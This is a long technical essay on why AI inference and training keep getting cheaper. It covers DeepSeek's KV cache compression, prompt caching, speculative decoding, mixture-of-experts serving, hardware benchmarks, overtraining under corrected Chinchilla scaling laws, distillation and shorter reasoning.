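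Lowering precision can save only a limited amount of memory. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a copy of the model's documentation, the newer V4.1-Flash stores its main cache in 4 bits per number, plus an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers. That averages 4.5 bits per number, 3.6 times less than 16 bits. Going down to one bit would shrink the cache by at most another factor of 4.5, and the model would probably stop working well long before that.

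### A smaller store of context

The size of the KV cache is the number of layers that keep one multiplied by the entries per token, the numbers per entry and the bits per number. DeepSeek has reduced most of these factors, and its reports are the best public record of how it did so.

V4 alternates between two kinds of attention from layer to layer. In the first, the model merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one, scores the merged entries using an index that takes little compute, and attends only to the 1,024 highest-scoring ones (512 in the smaller V4-Flash). This is sparse attention, because the model skips most of the context. In the second, it merges the entries of every 128 tokens and attends to all the merged entries. Both kinds also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. In a conversation of a million tokens, a new token uses about 1,000 of 250,000 merged entries in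 one layer and about 7,800 in the next, while ordinary attention would use a million entries in each layer.

*DeepSeek-V4* estimates that at this length the large model, V4-Pro, needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. V4-Flash needs 10% of the arithmetic and 7% of the cache. These figures are the best case, because attention accounts for most of the arithmetic only in very long conversations. In short ones, the saving is much smaller.

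In September 2026, V4.1-Flash reduced the cache again, from 3,514 bytes per token to 890, as NDTV Profit's *IPO-Bound DeepSeek Launches V4.1-Flash As Smallest Model In New AI Architecture* reports. Its layers now share cache entries, in addition to the merging and the 4-bit storage. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* puts the total reduction since DeepSeek's first model in 2023 at about 437-fold. A million-token conversation would have needed 389 gigabytes of cache in that first model, more than the combined memory of two of today's large chips, and now needs 0.9 gigabytes.

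Merging entries throws information away, whereas batching doesn't alter an answer. Wccftech's *DeepSeek Aims At Memory Shortage With Latest AI Model* raises the worry that a heavily compressed model will miss single details in long texts. DeepSeek's own tests show no overall loss. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long documents, V3.2 scored 40.2 before its final training stages, V4-Flash 44.7 and V4-Pro 51.5. But the V4 models were also trained on different data, and the gain from that could hide a loss from compression.

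The cache is also the clearest case of a serving cost that limits what a model can do. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains that beyond a fairly short context length, the original design's memory demands would have left a chip's arithmetic units almost idle. A method from 2019 made longer contexts practical but gave worse answers, and later methods recovered most of the quality. When working with external tools, V3.2 discarded its earlier reasoning each time the user sent a new message, whereas V4 keeps all of it because a million tokens of context are now practical to serve.

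### Reading prompts once, on separate chips

AI agents call a model repeatedly to finish a job, and they send the whole conversation with every call. With prompt caching, the server saves the KV cache of text it has already processed and loads it on the next call. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, lists off-peak prices per million tokens of $0.15 for new input, $0.003 for cached input and $0.60 for output.

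The 50-fold discount on cached tokens makes agents much cheaper to run. Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* describes a call-centre consultancy whose coding agents read 388.5 billion tokens in 27 days, 374.2 billion of them cached, and wrote 393 million. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, that work costs about $3,500. Without the cached rate, it would cost about $58,500, or 17 times as much.

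The saving from caching depends on how much text repeats. DeepSeek says that 96% of its customers' requests match stored data, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka modellerini daha ucuza çalıştıran altyapı açık kaynak oldu*. If 4% of input is new, caching would make reading 25 times cheaper if cached text cost nothing. The actual saving is smaller because the chip still has to fetch cached text from memory for every new token. The consultancy tried serving V4.1-Flash to its agents from a rented server with four chips. The server spent most of its time rereading old text and cost $441 a day, compared with $184 to $223 for the same work through DeepSeek's service.

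A new prompt of 100,000 tokens would occupy the example chip for 71 seconds, while everyone else on that chip waited for their next word. Large services therefore read prompts on one group of chips and generate text on another, passing the cache between them. Each group can then use the batch size that suits its work. This separation removes waiting but not computation, so the gain depends on the traffic. A smaller cache makes the transfer faster.

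V4.1-Flash goes further by using less of the model to read a prompt than to write a response. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash*, an engineer's analysis of the design (zartbot, 2026), a prompt passes through only 20 of the model's 40 layers. Reading uses 8 billion parameters per token and writing uses 16 billion, so the arithmetic for a new prompt falls by half.

### Drafting several tokens at once

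Speculative decoding, the drafting method that OpenAI used for GPT-5.6, produces more than one token each time the weights are fetched. The full model checks a draft of the next few tokens, and the software keeps those before the first one the model rejects. With the right rule for accepting tokens, the answers have exactly the same probabilities as they would without drafting, so the model's capability doesn't change.

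If each drafted token has a probability a of passing, and the procedure drafts k of them, the average yield is:

**tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)**

V4.1-Flash drafts five tokens at a time, according to vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. If 80% of drafted tokens passed, each pass would yield 3.7 tokens. OpenAI reported a far smaller gain of just over 15%, possibly because it was improving a system that already drafted tokens. Heavy use also reduces the benefit, because checking drafts uses spare arithmetic capacity, and a busy chip has little of it. Patel says the technique improves speed for an individual user but hurts cost efficiency.

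Speculative decoding is also harder to combine with a compressed cache. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) deals with systems that draft several alternative continuations at once. In V4, one cache entry can combine several tokens and is valid only for the exact text that came before, so the software has to keep the combined entries consistent with each alternative.

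### Mixture-of-experts models

A developer has to choose a mixture-of-experts design before training. Each layer of the model contains many small networks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. V4.1-Flash uses 6 of 384, plus one that every token shares, so generating a token uses 16 billion of its 552 billion parameters. This requires about a thirty-fifth of the arithmetic needed to use all of them.

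But a conventional model with 552 billion parameters would probably be of higher quality, and a fair comparison requires models of equal quality. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the gain in training efficiency at about two- or threefold.

The design also needs a very large number of users. Each expert receives on average one token in 64, so giving every expert the 70 tokens per pass that kept the example chip busy would take about 4,500 users at once. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) describes how the company spreads the experts over many chips, so that each chip fetches only a few experts and uses them on tokens from a huge batch. A four-chip server like the consultancy's can't reach that many simultaneous users.

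Spreading the experts across chips creates traffic between them. For V4, DeepSeek wrote software that sends data for one group of experts while computing another. With the same model and chips, it ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong existing software on general workloads, and up to 1.96 times as fast where quick responses matter most.

### New chips and racks

The results on NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a Chinese-language page of performance data, come from MLPerf, an industry benchmark with common rules. Companies run the tests themselves, but the rules require accuracy within about 1% of a 16-bit version for the language models below, so nobody can win by rounding too coarsely. Dividing each result by the number of chips gives these speeds:

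| Tokens per second per chip | B200 server | B300 server | GB200 rack | GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 7,320 | 8,790 | 6,750 | 8,660 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 11,630 | 13,940 | 12,220 | 14,530 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | no result | 246 | 215 | 271 |

All four systems belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The newer 300 series produces 19–28% more tokens per chip. A rack of 72 closely connected chips produces about as many tokens per chip as a server with eight. The rack's advantage should be greater where users want fast answers, because many chips can then share the work of each pass. DeepSeek R1 has more parameters than Llama, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of them per token, and it runs about 32 times as fast on the same chips. The design doesn't explain all of that gap, because the Llama test includes long documents.

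Estimates of the step from Hopper, the previous generation, to Blackwell differ much more:

- IT-Online's *Tokenomics and how inference providers are cutting AI costs* (2026), which presents Nvidia's case, reports up to 2.5 times the throughput per dollar at one hosting company and token costs up to ten times lower across several.
- The hosting company DeepInfra found that one B300 could handle a DeepSeek V4 workload that had needed four H200s.
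- NVIDIA claims 30 times the performance per watt on V4-Pro, at more than 150 tokens a second for each user.
- Patel also gives about 30-fold for DeepSeek models, based on the most optimised results in InferenceX, his firm's public benchmark.

Some of these figures are per dollar, some per chip and some per watt, but the speed at which the systems are compared probably matters more. An older chip may have to serve so few users to reach 150 tokens a second that each token becomes very expensive, which makes almost any newer system look excellent. For slow bulk work, a few-fold gain is more believable. IT-Online's example of a medical company that cut its costs by 90% is weaker evidence still, because the company also replaced a closed model with an open one.

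Software updates can keep raising a chip's output after a model is released. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), an InferenceX report, gives a headline figure of a 100-fold improvement in 26 days. The Context's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) cites a smaller gain from the same firm's data, with output on B200 chips rising about 1.7-fold, from roughly 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt on the day of release to nearly 500,000 by 5 June. The 100-fold figure probably mainly reflects how poor some of the first day's software was. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that this kind of tuning might yield a 20-fold gain over an early, careless version and perhaps a threefold gain many months later.

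### DeepSeek's serving costs

DeepSeek has published more about its costs than most developers, beginning in March 2025 with figures for the system that served its V3 and R1 models. Over one day, the system processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* gives the cost as $87,072, assuming each H800, a Hopper chip, rents for $2 an hour. That corresponds to about 1,800 chips running all day.

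A server with eight of these chips could read about 73,700 tokens a second, including cached ones, or write about 14,800. At $16 an hour, reading a million tokens cost 6 cents and writing a million cost 30 cents. Multiplying these by the day's traffic gives almost exactly the published total, so the figures are at least consistent. R1's prices per million tokens were 14 to 55 cents for input and $2.19 for output.

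Those prices produced the theoretical profit of 545%. The real profit was much lower because of discounts, V3's lower prices, and free use of DeepSeek's website and app. The calculation also counts only the cost of renting chips, and leaves out research staff and training.

In October 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software that runs its current service. ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* (2026) reports that the service brings in $38 an hour per chip at off-peak prices. In 2025, at R1's prices, it brought in about $13. Prices fell in between, about 3.7-fold for output and new input and 47-fold for cached input. At the old prices, an hour of chip time in 2026 would therefore have earned at least $139, more than ten times as much as in 2025.

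That implies about a fourfold gain a year in the work DeepSeek gets from each chip. The gain combines the effects of newer chips, a smaller active model, a compressed cache, more repeated text and better software. It overstates the saving in money because newer chips cost more. As DonanımHaber points out, the $38 is revenue, and DeepSeek hasn't disclosed its spending on hardware or electricity. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils open-source tool to cut AI operating costs for businesses*, adds that nobody had independently tested DeepInfer's efficiency when it came out.

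### Savings that multiply and savings that overlap

Savings multiply when they reduce different factors of the same product. Merging four tokens into one entry, sharing that entry between two layers and storing it in a quarter of the bits would shrink the cache 32-fold. The savings from prompt caching and half-depth reading also multiply, because caching removes most of the text to be read and half-depth reading halves the work on the rest.

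Other techniques relieve the same bottleneck, so their savings overlap. In the example with 80 users and short conversations, each token took 1.1 milliseconds of chip time. Storing the weights in half the space cuts the fetching time and makes room for 130 users. Chip time per token then falls by a little over a third, to 0.7 milliseconds. At that point arithmetic becomes the limit, so halving the cache as well would save nothing. Halving the cache first would have saved a lot, so the percentage each technique saves depends on the order in which the engineers adopted them.

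The same problem affects any attempt to divide the savings between hardware and software. Arithmetic in 4 bits saves time only on a chip built for it, and only with a model that tolerates the rounding. Patel says that DeepSeek shaped V3's experts for Hopper chips and V4's for Blackwell and Huawei chips, and doubts that anyone can separate the gains. He even says that three twofold improvements designed together can give a 100-fold gain instead of an eightfold one. That seems possible only if the original model was badly matched to its chip. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns of double counting, in which the same 4-bit saving appears once as a better algorithm and again as a better chip. This is another reason to treat the previous section's split of the price decline as rough.

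The essay also argues that gains from tuning can't continue exponentially, since no chip can be more than 100% busy. This is right for a fixed model on a fixed chip, but DeepSeek's 437-fold reduction in cache size came mostly from redesigning attention, and each new design raised the limit on how efficiently a chip could serve a model. Such a redesign requires a new training run, and the people who do it are working on the next model, so in this case the research that makes inference cheaper is part of the research that makes models better.

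### From cheaper generation to better training

Apart from allowing a longer usable context, most of these savings leave a model's abilities unchanged, but they could still improve its successor. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task many times. These attempts are ordinary inference, so anything that makes text cheaper to generate also makes this training cheaper. The same applies when developers use one model to generate synthetic data for training another.

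*DeepSeek-V4* gives direct evidence that the company uses its serving savings this way. The software ran up to 1.96 times as fast on workloads such as these training attempts, which often leave a chip with small, inefficient batches. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek generates text with the same 4-bit weights that it serves to customers. It trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then had the final model generate its own answers and learn from more than ten of these specialists. According to the report, DeepSeek's training systems made this practical for very long texts and sped up the release of new models.

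The next model, V4.1-Flash, fits the pattern. DeepSeek (2026) credits its results to new pretraining methods and "larger-scale RL", and says that it beat V4-Pro, which uses three times as many parameters per token. An update five weeks later scored higher and wrote shorter answers. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* reports that the company attributed the update's gains to reinforcement learning based on the model's own feedback. But V4.1-Flash also had a new architecture and more training text than V4-Pro. To isolate the effect of cheap generation, a developer would have to train the same model twice on the same budget, with and without the savings.

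A rough calculation suggests that the effect is real but modest. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses an estimate that the philosopher Toby Ord read off OpenAI's charts for o1, an early reasoning model. On the AIME mathematics contest, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, or about five points per doubling. If generation made up the whole cost of this training, DeepSeek's near-doubling of speed would therefore add about five points for the same money. Spending the saving on longer answers instead would add about nine points, because 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%.

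Epoch AI doubts that much can be concluded from the reinforcement-learning half of this. OpenAI's charts had no numbers on the computation axis, Ord had few data points, and better methods have probably made the curve steeper since. In one smaller experiment, a newer training method improved scores more than twice as fast as an older one.

Reinforcement learning has other costs besides generating tokens. The chips must also update the weights, and agents need simulated computers to practise on. DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands of these at once. If generation accounts for 60% of the bill, halving its cost lowers the total by only 30%. Training also requires tasks to practise on and reliable ways to grade the attempts, which cheaper tokens don't supply. Epoch AI thinks better and more varied tasks account for much of the progress in reinforcement learning since o1.

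## Training experiments on smaller models and shorter answers

Cheaper text generation makes some kinds of training cheaper. Developers also spend more on training to make generation cheaper, by producing a smaller model that answers equally well or one that needs fewer tokens to answer. Experiments measure this tradeoff better than price records do because researchers can change one thing at a time.

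### Half the parameters at the same loss

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the same budget can pay for a large model that reads little text or a small one that reads a lot. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models to find the best balance. They described the results with a formula that has separate terms for size and data:

**L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

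L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the minimum loss. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data. A developer can shrink the model and make up for it with more data, as long as the third term can still fall enough.

Hoffmann's team then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, this was close to the cheapest way to train a model to that loss. But the constants they published for the formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the errors to rounding and to a fitting procedure that stopped too early. They recovered 240 data points from one of the original charts and fitted the formula again:

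**L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658**

For Chinchilla, the size term is 0.0815 and the data term is 0.0752, which puts the loss 0.1567 above the floor. A model half the size has a size term of 0.1037, so its data term has to fall to 0.0530 to reach the same loss. That takes 3.65 trillion tokens, or 2.6 times as many. Half the parameters and 2.6 times the tokens make 1.3 times the training computation, and each token of every answer then takes half as much computation. This is overtraining, and repeating the calculation shows how quickly it gets expensive:

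| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training computation | Computation per answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1× | 1× |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 104 | 1.3× | 1/2 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,700 | 5.2× | 1/4 |
| 14 billion | 137 trillion | 9,800 | 20× | 1/5 |

Below about 10.7 billion parameters, the size term alone is more than 0.1567, so no amount of data would be enough.

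After processing about 2.5 trillion tokens, the 35-billion-parameter model has saved as much computation as its extra training used. DeepSeek's service handled 776 billion tokens a day in early 2025, some of them from cache, so a developer with that much traffic would break even within about a week. Shrinking the model from half the size to a quarter takes another 66 trillion tokens to break even, or about three months of the same traffic. Shrinking it from a quarter to a fifth takes over four years, by which time the model would be obsolete. These estimates count only operations. In practice developers break even sooner, because chips use their arithmetic units less fully when they generate text than when they train.

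With the original constants instead of the corrected ones, a model half the size would need only 2.6 trillion training tokens and 8% less training computation, wrongly suggesting that the smaller model takes less computation both to train and to run.

Even the corrected formula is less reliable for the smallest models in the table. In the experiments behind it, Hoffmann's team trained each model on at most 500 billion tokens, far fewer than 29 trillion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the advice on balancing size and data, but *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) reports that such formulas predict loss less well for overtrained models. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which size and data interact. On one large set of training runs, that formula predicted the effect of more data with less than half the error. The 1.3-fold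 figure for the first halving is therefore much more believable than the 20-fold figure in the last row.

### Estimates and tests of the exchange

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gave an influential early estimate that 10 to 100 times more training computation could cut the computation per answer about tenfold, with no loss of performance on most tasks. In the paper's calculation with Hoffmann's formula, overtraining gave only a fivefold cut for about 16 times the training computation, which is close to the last row of the table. The paper also gives an example in which overtraining alone shrinks Chinchilla tenfold, to 7 billion parameters, but the corrected fit rules that out because a model that small is below the limit.

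Another of their techniques was pruning. A developer removes the weights closest to zero, retrains the rest and repeats. Removing 20% of the remaining weights each round until a tenth are left takes about 4.5 times the original training computation. The pruning data came from image models, and the saving depends on chips that can skip the missing weights.

Later work sometimes simplifies these estimates. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that doubling training computation makes up for halving inference computation. The table suggests that the rate changes a lot from one halving to the next. The first halving requires 1.3 times the training computation, and the second requires four times as much again.

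More recently, *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested models that could make several attempts at each question. Every model had the same training budget and the same inference budget, so smaller models got more attempts. A model with 37 million parameters could make about 27 attempts in the time that one with 901 million made one. The best small, overtrained model beat the best model trained at the usual ratio on all eight tasks. On a set of simple reasoning problems, for example, it solved 58%, compared with 18% for the larger model.

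This supports overtraining, but the test favours small models because it counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, while a user would need some way to pick out the right one. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and on some tasks even the best model solved only about 1% of the questions. Roberts and colleagues found that overtrained models kept their advantage after further training on specific tasks, although the best amount of overtraining was then somewhat smaller.

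By then, developers had been overtraining commercial-scale models for years. Meta trained its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 per parameter, and Google trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 8 trillion, or about 890 per parameter.

### Smaller frontier models in 2023 and 2024

The best models also shrank for a while. According to *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), OpenAI's largest models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. But GPT-4o, released in 2024, probably had only about 200 billion, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

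OpenAI and Anthropic didn't publish these sizes, so Erdil inferred them from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30. Erdil compared these figures with calculations of how fast chips could serve versions of GPT-4 at different sizes, and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth as large. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Open models provide better evidence because their sizes are public. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did better overall on benchmarks than the original GPT-4.

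Erdil gives several reasons for the change. Demand surged after ChatGPT, which made overtraining worthwhile. Developers also stopped following Kaplan's older scaling laws, which had recommended larger models and less data than Hoffmann's did. Reasoning models and synthetic training data made cheap generation more valuable. Erdil also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models.

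The switch to Hoffmann's laws could happen only once, so Erdil gave about an 80% chance that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4. Open models, at least, have grown again. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters.

### How distillation works

An overtrained model can learn from ordinary text, whereas a distilled model, called the student, learns from another model, called the teacher. The process usually goes like this:

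1. The developer trains a teacher or picks an existing model.
2. The teacher answers a large set of questions and writes out its reasoning. Where the developer can check the answers, it often discards the wrong ones.
3. The student learns to predict the teacher's answers token by token, just as it would learn from any other text.
4. The student writes its own answers, the teacher scores every token in them, and the training software adjusts the student's weights to match the teacher more closely.

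Some developers stop after the third step. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains why the fourth helps. A student that has seen only the teacher's answers hasn't learned what to do after a mistake that the teacher would never make, and in a long answer one early mistake can lead to many more. The penalty for each token in the fourth step is:

**penalty = log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)**

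If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher would have given it 5%, the penalty is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. If the two probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one grade for a whole answer, so a failing grade on a 5,000-token solution doesn't show where the mistake was. The teacher grades each of the 5,000 tokens, and it needs only a single forward pass because the text already exists.

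Developers can also distil during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Suppose the next word in a medical article is "aspirin". In ordinary training, the student learns only that this word was right. A teacher model might give aspirin a probability of 40%, ibuprofen 30% and paracetamol 20%, so the student learns about several words from the same example.

### Distilled models and directly trained models

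Whether distillation saves computation depends on who pays for the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, ran a large controlled study at Apple, with students and teachers of up to 12.6 billion parameters. They add up the cost roughly as follows, where S stands for the student and T for the teacher:

**total computation ≈ 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T**

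The terms are the compute for training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher. Training a student with 2 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. Running a teacher with 8 billion parameters on those tokens takes 3.2 × 10²¹, and training that teacher on 160 billion tokens takes 7.7 × 10²¹. The total is 5.5 times the compute needed to train the student directly on the same text, or 2.3 times if the teacher already exists.

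Busbridge and colleagues found that a developer who has to train a teacher for a single student always gets a better student by spending the whole budget on direct training. If the teacher already exists, or will serve many students, distillation produces a better student up to a certain budget, which grows with the size of the student. Beyond that budget, direct training catches up.

A student model can benefit from a teacher no larger than itself. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) pretrained the same 1.7-billion-parameter student with 24 different teachers. A teacher of the same size, trained on the same amount of text as the student, improved the student's benchmark scores by an average of 1.5%. A same-size teacher trained on 300 billion tokens improved them by 4.3%, but an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on the same number of tokens improved them by only 2.8%. This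 may be because a teacher much more capable than the student is harder to imitate.

But these gains are small for the computation they require. The 4.3% improvement would take the student's average score from 40.1% to about 41.8%. Lu and Liu also trained the same model without a teacher on 80 billion tokens instead of 50 billion, and it scored 41.9%. That took 1.6 times the student's original training computation, whereas training the teacher took six times as much.

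The savings are much larger in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason. Three comparisons used the 2024 AIME mathematics contest:

- *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model. The one that learned from the much larger R1 scored 72.6%, and the one that went through large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher scored 47.0%.
- Alibaba's Qwen team started with a small model that had already imitated a teacher and scored 55.0%. As Thinking Machines Lab reports, reinforcement learning raised it to 67.6% in 17,920 chip-hours, and having a teacher grade its tokens raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. At $2 an hour, that is about $36,000 against $3,600.
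- In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter teacher took a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 10% to above 41% in 150 training updates. Direct reinforcement learning reached 35% after 240.

None of these figures includes the computation used to train the teacher. In the last comparison, the teacher had already gone through 105 reinforcement learning updates. If the computation per update is proportional to the size of the model, those updates took as much computation as about 490 updates of the student, or twice what the student received in the direct run.

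### The order of development

Distillation is cheap for large developers because they have already paid for the teacher, which they built to sell or to learn from. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distilling from such teachers as a standard procedure. Alibaba trained two large models, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters, and used them as teachers for six smaller models with 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters.

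When a developer distills a frontier model into a cheaper one, the two models are successive stages of the same process. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on a new model and $10 million on distilling it into a small one that matches last year's best, which cost $200 million. The developer could not have made the small model for $10 million without the $500 million one, so someone who looks only at the small model will wrongly conclude that training has become 20 times cheaper.

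If spending on the best models stopped, serving software and chips could still improve, and developers could overtrain more and keep distilling the teacher models they had. But they would stop getting better teachers to distill.

### Longer and shorter reasoning

Developers can also use less computation for training and more for each answer. The simplest way is to generate many answers and keep one that passes a check. For tasks where answers are easy to check reliably, such as writing computer programs that have automatic tests, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a million times more inference computation could replace about a thousand times more training. Where checking is difficult, they found a much smaller range, with about 28 times more inference making up for 10 times less training.

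Reasoning models can make up for less training by generating more tokens, even on questions without an automatic check, because they use the extra tokens to work through a problem and correct themselves. MIRI compared models with different amounts of training computation on GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, models with about 10²⁵ operations of training needed 111,300 tokens, and models with a tenth of that training needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. That is within the range Villalobos and Atkinson had predicted before reasoning models existed. If the models with less training were also smaller, each token took less computation, so inference computation may have increased less than 14-fold.

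Longer reasoning isn't always the best use of computation. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) had one teacher model answer the same questions with and without written reasoning, then trained student models of five sizes on each set of answers. A 3-billion-parameter student trained with reasoning scored 55.4% on open-ended mathematics problems, slightly better than a 14-billion-parameter student trained without it. But the smaller student's answers were at least seven times as long as those of a 3-billion-parameter student trained without reasoning. If the 14-billion-parameter student's answers were about as short as the latter's, the 3-billion-parameter student that reasoned needed around 1.5 times as much computation per question as the larger one.

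With computation held equal, a larger model with short answers was the better choice in most of the tests. Reasoning was better only for open-ended tasks and models with at least 7 billion parameters. Wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones, so much of the extra text came from failed attempts.

Developers can train models to write less text. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes long-to-short distillation, in which an expensive model explores a problem at length and a cheaper one learns from its successful solutions. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports an experiment where a model learned from a teacher model to reason briefly, without losing performance and without any reward for right answers. Boizard and colleagues found that mixing 25–50% reasoning examples into ordinary training data improved mathematics scores while keeping answers short.

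Epoch AI gives an example of reasoning becoming much shorter between model generations. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath at high reasoning effort. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million. Token use fell about ninefold, but each token was about three times as expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

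The comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from training the model to be brief. GPT-5.2 was also a more capable model, and a more capable model may do in one step what a weaker one has to work out in writing. Epoch AI notes that models have been getting better at problems they must solve in a single forward pass, apparently not because of reinforcement learning. The two models also ran at different effort settings. Still, the efficient model was a new flagship run at low effort, and work that raised its best score probably also made the old score cheaper to reach.

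### Small models without a large teacher

Some cheap models don't depend on a frontier training run. For instance, a developer can train a model half the size of Chinchilla on more data without first training Chinchilla, though this overtraining takes extra computation.

Reinforcement learning can also work on small models that have not first learned to reason from a teacher. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, lists several successes with such models at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. One of them, DAPO, started from the same 32-billion-parameter model as DeepSeek. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that DAPO scored about two points higher on standard mathematics tests than a distilled version of that starting model. DeepSeek's 25-point gap therefore partly reflects the method it used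 for the direct run, and a better method can remove the need for a teacher on at least some tasks.

Reinforcement learning may still cost more than distillation. According to *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), reinforcement learning at this size typically requires over 64 chips and 10,000 training problems. Distilling the model in that study took at most 16 chips and 920 examples.

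Some apparent counterexamples also depended on a larger model. The survey describes DeepScaleR, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters that beat OpenAI's o1-preview on the AIME after reinforcement learning. Its developers had started from a model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Even models that weren't distilled may have been trained on synthetic text from larger models, and outsiders can rarely check this.

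The same uncertainty applies to companies that keep up with the frontier on small budgets. Epoch AI's *keeping up with the gpts* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in a year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training computation. These companies may have found more efficient methods, or they may have learned partly from the outputs of stronger models, which is called distillation. Epoch AI thinks distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and are more brittle elsewhere, so benchmark scores are a poor way to tell which explanation is right.

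## Comparisons of training methods across scales

Distillation and overtraining make an existing capability cheaper, but neither gives a developer with a fixed training budget a better flagship model. Other methods may do both. Researchers distinguish the two kinds by comparing methods at several levels of training compute, because a method that saves little compute in a small run can save a lot in a large one.

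### Two curves with different slopes

Researchers usually measure an improvement in training methods by how much computation it saves. If a new method reaches a given loss with a third of the old method's computation, its gain is threefold. An earlier analysis of hundreds of language models estimated that better methods produced a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, assuming that each gain is the same at every scale.

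In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations had made training more efficient. They took a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced its parts with older versions, one at a time. Most of the replacements made little difference. A newer activation function had saved about 15% of the computation, and newer schedules for the size of each weight adjustment had saved less than 5%. The two biggest gains came from a better optimizer and from moving one normalization step, each of which improved efficiency 1.87-fold.

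The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four modern parts predicts a combined gain of 3.43-fold, but when Gundlach and colleagues replaced all four with older parts at once, the difference was only 1.33-fold. Older parts probably work better with one another than they do in a modern model.

Nothing here comes close to 22,000. So the team trained models of many sizes and compared the transformer with the LSTM, the leading design for text before 2017. They fitted a curve to each, where C is training compute and the loss is the part above an assumed floor of 1.9:

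**transformer loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)**

**LSTM loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)**

The transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster. The costs below assume the chip from the earlier example, which rents for $2 an hour and performs 10¹⁸ operations per hour.

| Training compute | Cost | Transformer loss | LSTM loss | Compute an LSTM needs to match the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 0.2 cents | 3.5 | 3.9 | 6× |
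| 10¹⁸ | $2 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 91× |
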